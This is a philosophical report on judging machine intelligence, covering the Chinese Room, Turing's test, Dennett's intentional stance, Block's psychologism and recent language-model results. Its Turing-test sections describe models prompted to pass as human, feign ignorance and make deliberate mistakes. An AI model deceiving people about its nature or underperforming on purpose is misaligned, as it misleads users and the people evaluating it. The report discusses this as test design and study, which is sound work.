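# Function or Mechanism: How to Judge Whether a System Is Intelligent, and the Dispute over the Chinese Room

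## What is being judged, and by which standard

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes a system intelligent. Some judge a system by what it does, others by the steps that produce its behavior, the causal roles of its inner states, or the material it is made of. Alan Turing gave the dispute its modern form in 1950, when he proposed testing machines by conversation. In 1980 John Searle published the most famous argument in the dispute, the Chinese Room, which he took to prove that no program is enough for understanding, however well it performs. For decades the machines in the dispute were imaginary. Now there are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, and researchers can study both what they do and some of what happens inside them.

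Suppose someone asks such a model whether a full glass of water will overflow when the ice cube floating in it melts. The model correctly replies that it will not, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. Two people then predict how the model would answer follow-up questions, such as what happens if the water is salty (it overflows slightly) or if the cube has a coin frozen into it (the level falls). They agree on every answer the model would give, including its mistakes, but one concludes that the model is intelligent and the other does not. Asking the model more questions cannot settle this, since they already agree on how it would reply.

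Published opinion divides in a similar way. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their evidence is performance. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes it as a series of tiers, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving to revolutionary discoveries, and reports that leading models already meet all but the last. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) grants the models much of this competence, including multistep reasoning, but denies that they have human-like understanding. These verdicts may not conflict, because one is about intelligence and the other is about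 understanding.

### Four things that come apart

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block gives a workable definition of intelligence as a capacity to solve problems, decide and figure things out, with examples ranging from mathematics problems to how spaghetti is made. A capacity can go unused, so a system can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it. Block also points out that "solve" and "decide" are themselves mental words, so the definition leaves open whether intelligence is anything more than behaviour.

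Understanding is harder to define, because explanations of it tend to rely on synonyms such as "grasp". Understanding a sentence, for example, is grasping what it means, and understanding melting ice is grasping why the water level stays the same. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. Functional understanding can be tested, but someone who means the human kind will regard the same test as indirect evidence at best. Much of the dispute over the Chinese Room is about whether the human kind is really something beyond functional understanding.

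Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief that the moon is full is about the moon. Despite the name, it has no special connection to intending. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which a system's states have for the system itself, from derived intentionality, which people assign. The word "moon" has derived intentionality because it is about the moon only through speakers using it that way.

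Block argues that intelligence and intentionality can each occur without the other. Words on a page are about things but have no intelligence. To show intelligence without intentionality, he imagines particles in a swamp coming together, by an extremely unlikely chance, into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of your brain. If it is connected to inputs and outputs and given an arithmetic problem, it responds intelligently. But no information about Bernini has ever reached it, so Block denies that it is thinking about Bernini, even when it goes through the process that in you is the thought that Bernini vandalized the Pantheon. He concludes that intelligence depends on what a system can do from now on, while intentionality depends partly on its causal history. He expects little disagreement about the role of history, which seems too confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The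 Chinese Room Argument* describes internalist theories on which a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states of the same system, and it is hard to see why those connections would depend on the system's past.

Consciousness, in the sense that causes most difficulty, is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, call this phenomenal consciousness and distinguish it from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and action. They treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, since consciousness concerns being and intelligence concerns doing.

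This report covers intelligence, understanding and intentionality. It discusses consciousness only for the arguments that depend on it. Searle stated his conclusion in terms of understanding in 1980, and in terms of consciousness and intentionality thirty years later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift. A reader who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program produces understanding without experience.

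### Four standards

The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs to be described at several levels. His example, which appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, was a cash register. One can describe what it computes (addition), the procedure it follows (adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine), or its wires and transistors. Chandaria and colleagues read these as levels of input-output behaviour, algorithm and physical realisation. Three of the standards for judging a mind correspond to these levels.

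The performance standard covers only what a system does and would do in other circumstances. The internal-processing standard concerns how the system processes information to get from input to output. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could match in all actual and potential behaviour and still differ in the processing that makes behaviour intelligent. His example is a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation. The material standard concerns what the system is physically made of and whether that material has the powers a mind requires.

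Causal role, the remaining standard, has no level of its own in Marr's scheme. It identifies an inner state by its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a heart, which counts as a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. In the cash register, "carry one" is any state that arises when a column passes nine and that adds one to the next column. A voltage or the position of a lever can play that role.

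Causal role and internal processing are closely related standards. Many thinkers are computational functionalists, who treat the two as the same because they take the causal roles that matter to be roles in information processing. A biological functionalist, however, might say that the role of pain includes effects on hormones that no description of information processing captures. The two standards can also differ in how much detail they consider. Block describes two multipliers that take and return decimal numbers. One works in decimal throughout, and the other converts to binary, multiplies, and converts back. They give identical outputs by different computations. Yet each could have a state that plays the role of a running total, and someone who cares only about that role has no reason to tell them apart.

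These differences are easy to miss because papers use "functionalism" and "functional" in different senses. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), functionalism is the view that a thing's behavior determines what it is. In *Against Coercion* (2026), it is the view that a mental state depends on its causal role inside the system. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) contrasts functional models with structural ones, whose inner architecture and processes must correspond closely to those of a natural system. So "it functions like a mind" can refer to a system's outputs or make a much stronger claim about its inner states.

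"Mechanism" is even more ambiguous. *Against Coercion* uses the word for whatever a language model has learned to do internally to predict text, as opposed to the prediction goal itself. Chandaria and colleagues also use it for the physical mechanisms that are necessary for consciousness according to some theories. Two people can therefore agree that mechanism matters and behaviour does not, even if one means that a silicon chip with the right algorithm would think and the other means that no silicon chip could.

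### Three devices that add

Arithmetic makes the standards easier to compare because nobody disputes the right answers. For example, three devices might each accept two ten-digit numbers (with leading zeros where necessary), print the sum after exactly one second, and reject any other input.

The table device stores every answer in advance. There are 10^10 possible numbers for each position, so there are 10^20 pairs, and each sum takes about 35 bits. The whole table would need roughly 440 exabytes, or about 22 million 20-terabyte hard drives, which is absurd for an adder but physically possible.

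The carrying device works through the ten columns from right to left. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries a one if the result exceeds nine. It needs only the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying.

The simulating device runs a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a careful bookkeeper with a simulated pencil and paper. The bookkeeper adds the numbers the way people learn to in school, checks the result, and writes it down. The device prints what the bookkeeper wrote.

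| Standard | Table device | Carrying device | Simulating device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Correct on all 10^20 pairs | The same | The same |
| Internal processing | Retrieves a stored sum | Adds column by column | Adds column by column, in a description of the bookkeeper; updates equations for neurons, in a description of the program |
| Causal role | No state that acts as a carry | States that act as carries and partial sums | Those states, plus others that act as remembering the rule, or wanting to check |
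| Material | Electronics | Electronics | Electronics |

By performance, the devices are equal, so any judgment about the carrying device must also apply to the table. A defender of that standard can fairly object that the example is rigged, because performance includes what a system would do in other circumstances. Without the artificial refusal of longer numbers, the table would fail at an eleventh digit, while a carrying program that repeats its step for as long as there are columns would keep working.

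Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds a definition on this difference. Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the length of the system's description:

I = log N / C

Counting one output per entry, as Choi does for tables, the adding table scores about 2 × 10^-20. If a carrying program takes 1,000 bits to write down, the same program scores about 0.07 on ten-digit numbers and 6.6 on thousand-digit numbers. For Choi, a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while its outputs grow without bound, and memorizes if its description grows with its outputs. What the system is made of doesn't matter. By this standard, a circuit with separate hardware for each of ten columns also fails to know addition, even though it carries in every column, because longer numbers would need more hardware.

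By the internal-processing standard, the carrying device adds and the table device only retrieves, which is the verdict most people want. But this standard has its own difficulty, because the carrying device also contains a table, which lists the hundred single-digit sums. One reply draws on Block's account of explanation in cognitive science. On this account, cognitive scientists explain a clever capacity by breaking it into simpler ones until they reach primitive parts. Only the input and output of those parts matter to the explanation, and how they work is a question for another science. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, whether it consists of switches and an electromagnet or, as in one of Block's drawings, a cat and three mice.

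But this standard leaves open how large a primitive part may be. A device could add ten-digit numbers in blocks of two digits, with a table of 10,000 sums and five rounds, or in blocks of five digits, with 10^10 sums and two rounds. With blocks of ten digits, it needs only one round and is the original table. Somewhere in this series adding becomes retrieval, and anyone who uses the standard must either specify where or accept that the difference is one of degree. Choi's criterion does not help much, because even the ten-digit table would count as knowing addition if a loop applied it to successive blocks and carried between them.

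The material standard does not distinguish between the devices either, and hardly anyone thinks it should for addition. Chandaria and colleagues remark that a simulated calculator is a real calculator, because it gives 4 when you type in 2 + 2. By the same reasoning, the simulating device really adds. But the causal-role and material standards disagree about whether it also contains someone who understands addition. If the right causal roles are enough for a mind, a sufficiently faithful simulated bookkeeper has one, but if a mind needs the specific physical powers of neurons, the device only adds.

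### How a large language model works

A large language model operates on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes something like its possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it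 to the text, and runs the model again.

What the layers do depends on the weights, billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training. At first the only goal is to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and the result, in Lin's phrase, is "not a table of canned completions". Later stages train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, on human ratings of its answers and, for reasoning models, on working through intermediate steps before answering. Lin stresses that this fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and does not add a removable filter. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so within a conversation the model has those weights and the text it is given.

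Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training goal, but still cannot predict from them what a model will be able to do. Similarly, someone could know every neuron equation in the simulating device's program without noticing that the bookkeeper carries digits when adding. A full list of the multiplications a language model performs to add two ten-digit numbers also does not show whether it retrieves the sum, carries, or does something else. The model cannot be storing the complete table of sums, because a trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and the table needs about 200 million times as many. A combination of small tables and shortcuts would fit easily, but finding out whether a model uses one requires working out what its trained weights do.

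## The case for judging by performance

Teachers and employers judge minds by what people do, without inspecting their neurons. The simplest argument for the performance standard is that machines should be judged the same way. Behaviourists defend a strong version of the standard, on which having a mental trait consists in being able or disposed to behave in certain ways. Once everyone agrees on a system's performance, there is then no further question about whether it has the trait. A more modest version is that good enough performance is sufficient evidence of a mind, whatever a mind turns out to be. The best-known arguments for the standard mostly support the modest version.

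### Turing's argument

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with the question "Can machines think?" but replaces it within a paragraph. He considers it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think", because that would make it a matter for an opinion poll. He later calls the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". His replacement is based on a party game in which a man and a woman, seated apart from an interrogator, answer typed questions. The interrogator tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to pass for the woman and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most people now understand the Turing test as a simpler game in which a machine and a person each try to convince a judge that they are the human.

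Typed answers keep irrelevant differences out of the judgment. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, just as nobody marks a person down for losing a race against an aeroplane. Conversation also lets the interrogator bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate, and takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764, giving 105621 instead of 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

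Turing recognizes a weakness in his test. A man pretending to be a calculating machine would fail immediately, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Likewise, a machine might fail to imitate people while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. He therefore treats passing the test as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

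Turing's longest reply about the mind itself is to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answers that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people avoid this problem by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He adds that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines a machine answering questions about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", which a recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not do. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day"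 would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

The viva is the stronger part of the reply. The appeal to politeness is vulnerable because people have more than behaviour to judge each other by. I know that I think, and that other people have brains and childhoods much like mine, so I can refuse to extend the convention to machines without doubting my neighbours. The viva assumes only that further questions will reveal the difference between understanding and parroting, whether or not the machine resembles us. The thing to judge is therefore performance under questioning rather than any single impressive output.

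Turing also had a theory about why people resist calling a machine intelligent. When someone explains how a machine could do something clever, he says, the audience is unimpressed, because any method a machine uses must be mechanical and so seems "really rather base". If he is right, looking inside a machine will lower people's opinion of it whatever they find, and judging by performance protects against this prejudice. But his theory applies only to critics who would reject every mechanism, not to someone who accepts an adding device that carries digits but rejects one that looks up stored sums.

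Turing wanted his test to cover machines whose builders had used largely experimental methods and so could not satisfactorily describe how the machines work. Large language models fit this description closely. A judge who had to understand the mechanism first could say very little today about whether they are intelligent.

### Dennett on belief and prediction

Turing avoided defining thinking, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an account of belief that also relies on behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone facing a chess computer could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program, assuming that the machine works as designed (the design stance). They could also assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are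 and will choose a good move (the intentional stance). Against a strong chess program, the intentional stance is the only one that a human opponent has time to use.

Taking the intentional stance means working out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and wants. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. He imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and still miss that countless other movements, or a few spoken words, would have placed the same order. The pattern they miss is real, and people describe it by talking about beliefs.

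Critics object that this makes it too easy to count as having beliefs, since one can also predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett accepts this consequence and places thermostats and people on one scale, with people vastly further along it because the predictions about them are so much richer.

Under Dennett's stance, an attribution of belief can still fail. Suppose two people predict a language model's answers about melting ice, as in the example at the start of this report, by asking what someone would say if they knew that floating ice displaces its own weight of water. On Dennett's view, they have no further fact about belief to disagree over. But if they had to memorize a list of odd mistakes that no one with that knowledge would make, the attribution would be failing, and they should withdraw or narrow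 it.

### The other minds reply

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. The answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that the person understands none of the conversation and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he reports an objection he heard at Yale, now known as the other minds reply. According to this reply, our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behaviour, so if a computer passes the same behavioural tests, anyone who credits people with understanding must credit the computer too.

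Searle replies that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that he must be attributing more than the right processes and outputs, because those can exist without the mental state. He adds that a science of the mind takes the existence of minds for granted, as physics does with physical objects.

This is the right kind of answer to a strict behaviourist, although it depends on the Chinese Room, since only someone already convinced by the room will grant that the processes and outputs can occur without understanding. It is much weaker against the modest version of the performance standard. Understanding could be more than behaviour and still be detected through behaviour, as a fever is more than a thermometer reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the argument describes a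 related complaint about aliens. If visitors from another planet conversed with us fluently, presupposing that humans have minds would not tell us whether the visitors did. We would go by what they said and did, and the critics ask why we should judge a robot differently.

Language models differ from the aliens in a way that helps Searle. Unlike the aliens, a language model became fluent by predicting billions of pages of human writing, so it would tend to sound like someone who understands whether or not it understands anything. Its fluency is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the aliens' would be. This training greatly weakens the evidence from a moving description of grief, because the training text is full of such descriptions, but it has much less effect on the evidence from a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

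### Language models in the Turing test

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play his game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He was too optimistic about the date. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

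In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-participant version of the test with 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would be judged human half of the time. To make the timing plausible, the software delayed each of the machine's messages by about 0.3 seconds per character.

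The language models GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, including recent news. The persona prompt also told it to be a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short messages, never ends a sentence with a period, and neither knows much about the world nor pretends to. GPT-4o played with the basic prompt only.

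The fourth system was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA searches each message for keywords and fits the user's words into a stored template, so "I am worried about my exam" might produce "How long have you been worried about your exam?" It has no information about exams or worry. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that their interrogators could tell a weak system from a human.

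| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human significantly more than half the time in both groups, so it passed by the usual rules. In earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

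The same table is also good evidence that this test measures intelligence badly. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a proof, and ELIZA can do neither, yet they did about equally well. The 2023 test had a similar result, with ELIZA's success rate of 22% slightly exceeding that of the best GPT-3.5 prompt. Some interrogators in 2025 judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when the prompt changed, although its weights and therefore its abilities stayed the same. Turing's forecast also set a low bar, requiring the machine to fool interrogators only 30% of the time, and ELIZA came within three points of that with the Prolific group.

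Jones and Bergen largely agree, and describe the test as one of humanlikeness. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something that an AI would know was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. To pass, a machine now has to feign ignorance more generally, beyond the deliberate arithmetic errors that Turing described.

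They insist that a model cannot win through superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person in every game. That seems too strong, because the median game lasted only eight messages, and in so short a chat a convincing style could be most of what makes one witness seem more human than the other. A defender of the performance standard should give up the five-minute chat and keep the viva. GPT-4.5's passing score shows that it could pass for a person in a short conversation, which matters for fraud, but the score adds little to what harder questions would reveal about the model's intelligence.

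### From imitation to problem solving

Chen and colleagues list the 73% result first among several in their February 2026 commentary in *Nature*. They add that readers have preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts, that models have helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, and that models have proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments then confirmed. They apply the standard that people apply to each other, a wide range of abilities at a decent level. Daily Nous quotes them as wanting to "make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases". A fair comparison in this sense doesn't require a machine to do what no single person can, or to do things the way people do.

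Two replies soon followed. *Turing cycles* (2026) accepts that the best systems do many of the clever things people do and are not confined to one kind of task. But it complains that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history, and doubts that the question is a good one. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's website, objects that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions. It says that people who infer general intelligence from benchmark results confuse "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself".

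"Approximation" could mean two things here. An approximation of a function normally gives wrong values somewhere. If that is the complaint, the models do worse than an intelligent system would on some tasks outside the benchmarks, and finding those tasks would make the case. The commentary's standard can accommodate any that turn up. But if a system could count as a mere approximation even when it got everything right, the complaint is about something other than performance, and the limits of benchmarks don't support it.

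One familiar limit of performance tests is that a model may have seen the answers in training. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) avoided this by using 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a leading expert up to a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the correct final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. When its answer differed from the human solution, the mistake was sometimes in the human solution. The model cannot have retrieved these answers, so most of the small discount we would apply to a score on familiar material is unnecessary. But experts had posed each problem and defined it well, so a high score is no evidence that the model can choose which calculations are worth doing.

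On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which nobody had been able to solve and which carries a Millennium Prize of a million dollars. It asks whether the standard equations for the flow of a fluid in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work, who called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess match in which a computer beat the world champion. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone, but notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. This makes it harder to infer from the result that the model is intelligent. TheoPhysEval provides clearer evidence about a model working alone, though its problems were far easier.

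Turing had already answered the objection that such results are only computation. He thought mathematicians and philosophers were especially prone to the fallacy that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. People who assume this will also see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". But every proof works out consequences, and those of the Navier–Stokes equations still had to be worked out after the equations were written down in the nineteenth century.

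How the models reached this level also bears on his other worry, about thinking that differs from ours. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes his research group in Cambridge, which has tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how humans do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without such insights, and he says that one of the main motivations for his group's work has disappeared. Someone judging by performance can count these proofs without waiting for a project like his to make machines reason as mathematicians do.

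### Proofs without understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They grant that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object that AI companies treat solving them as a benchmark. In the passage that Gowers quotes, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days.

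The signatories of the declaration want to protect the understanding of human mathematicians. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, a summary by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026), they see famous problems as landmarks whose solutions have usually brought new methods, which other people then simplify over years until students can learn them. They worry that a flood of quick answers will bypass this process. They allow that an AI might produce ideas that are both correct and new, but say that mathematicians would still have to develop those ideas and connect them with the rest of the subject. Someone could agree with all of this and still believe that the models understand mathematics perfectly well, so the declaration is not expert testimony that they perform without understanding.

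Among people, proving a hard theorem has been a good sign of understanding because hardly anyone could do it without understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes the community's view that proofs lose their value as a proxy for understanding when something can generate them without it. If proofs can be generated without understanding, a proof from a model does not by itself establish that the model understands.

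Sanderson wants another proxy. He proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they have for proofs of open problems. His proposal is about rewarding people, but a model could attempt such an explanation too, and judges would assess it as they would a viva. M. Levent Doğan, one of two contributors to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), questions why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the deeper part. The other contributor, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, observes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one of them to absorb. A standard for understanding that required a full grasp of everything one relies on would exclude most mathematicians.

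Gowers refused to sign partly because he does not accept the ranking of aims. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and he thinks both are legitimate. He thinks a solved problem can be valuable in itself, though this does not settle what solving it shows about the solver.

### Potemkin understanding

Every examination samples a few performances and infers the rest. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett calls the inference behind the Turing test the quick-probe assumption, which is that nothing could pass the test without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He illustrates it with a joke test for great cities. A city is great if, on a random day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles de brochet à la Nantua, a dish of pike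 dumplings, for lunch. The test works well until a small town's chamber of commerce hears about it and, to pass it, hires forty musicians, ten basketball players and a cook, and rents a cheap Rembrandt.

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that passing an exam designed for people need not show that a language model understands a concept. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so examiners can find a small set of "keystone" questions that a person will answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly in every case. But a model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, and so answer every keystone question correctly while making mistakes elsewhere. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

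In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the user asks it to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

The main experiment covers 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Seven models first had to define each concept, which they did correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate, which measures failure on these tasks after a correct definition, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that random guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55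 means the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

A second experiment asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether that example fit the concept. On the same kind of scale as before, inconsistency ranged from close to zero for some reasoning models of early 2025 to more than half for GPT-4o. That spread makes it risky to treat potemkins as a fixed property of language models. The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations before GPT-6 Astra, and its rates are evidence only about those models.

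The argument also depends heavily on people differing from models. But students do recite definitions they cannot apply, which is why Turing's examiners needed the viva. If many people who can define a Nash equilibrium would fail to pick one out, then the definition is not a keystone, and the models' failures look more like human ones. The rhyme example is more persuasive than the averages because it is hard to imagine a person who can explain the rhyme scheme, hear that a word breaks it, and still offer that word.

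Dennett's account easily explains the example. An agent that believed alternate lines should rhyme, and wanted to do as the user asked, would have chosen a rhyming word. GPT-4o did not, so the intentional stance gave a wrong prediction, and to that extent the model lacked the belief.

### Whether the critics want more performance

Mancoridis and colleagues gathered this evidence against the models by asking more questions and grading the answers, without examining the models' internal workings. They also define understanding by performance, since a system understands a concept when its verdicts match f* on every example, whatever produced the verdicts. If a later model had no potemkins, the paper would give no reason to deny that it understands. The paper criticizes the habit of testing machines with exams built for people.

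The warnings about benchmarks also amount to demands for performances that are wider or harder to fake, as do Sanderson's motivated explanations when applied to a machine. To find out whether a critic wants more than that, we can ask what they would say about a system that met every such demand, including those nobody has thought of yet. Searle would not change his verdict, because his room already answers as well as a native speaker, so he objects to the performance standard itself. Anyone who denies intelligence to a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation also objects to that standard, since the machine would pass any viva of limited length.

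Even someone who cares only about performance cannot test all of it, because the standard covers what a system would do in circumstances no one has tried, and every test is finite. An examiner who had checked a million sums on the carrying device from the first section would have good reason to trust it on the rest. Seeing that it carries would give the examiner a much better reason, because the procedure explains why the untested sums will also come out right. The examiner needs this kind of reason even more for a language model with potemkins, since its successes do not generalize as a person's would. Knowledge of the internal processing would then be evidence about performance, and a behaviourist could welcome it as such.

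## The case that internal processing decides

In 1981 Ned Block defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. On this view, two systems could do the same things in every actual and possible circumstance, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Similarly, Block thinks the way a device adds would matter even if someone had checked every possible sum.

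To prove this, Block needs an example of something with all the right behaviour and no intelligence. He first improves the behaviourist's definition of intelligence several times, so that the example will count against the best version of that definition.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest definition of intelligence is passing the Turing test. By this definition the test is never wrong, even when a machine passes by luck or fails because of a loose cable. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass is better, since a machine can have the disposition and still fail a particular test.

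But human judges still decide, and they may reject an intelligent machine because it sounds like a machine, or accept a mindless one such as ELIZA. Block therefore removes the judge. He also grants the behaviourist a purely behavioural definition of a "sensible" series of replies, though he doubts anyone can supply one. Intelligence then becomes a disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, including questions no judge asks.

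The word "disposition" creates another problem. Someone who is paralysed, or who has decided to pretend to be stupid, is not disposed to reply sensibly but is no less intelligent. Philosophers had used similar cases against behaviourist accounts of pain. Hilary Putnam, for example, imagined a community of people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Block therefore refers to a capacity instead, which both the paralysed person and the pretender keep. His final version defines conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

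The old objections do not work against this version. A good actor can fake pain without feeling any, but an actor would seem to need intelligence to fake it perfectly in reply to every possible question.

### The machine that searches stored conversations

Block's counterexample starts from the fact that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a very large team of programmers going through all of them and keeping those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give that party a specific personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions.

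In the string version, the machine stores these conversations as a list. The judge might begin with "Is it raining there?" The machine finds every stored conversation that opens with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, perhaps "Pouring, and I left the washing out." If the judge then asks why Bertha doesn't bring it in, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth. It appears to remember the washing, but it only matches sentences and copies out the next one.

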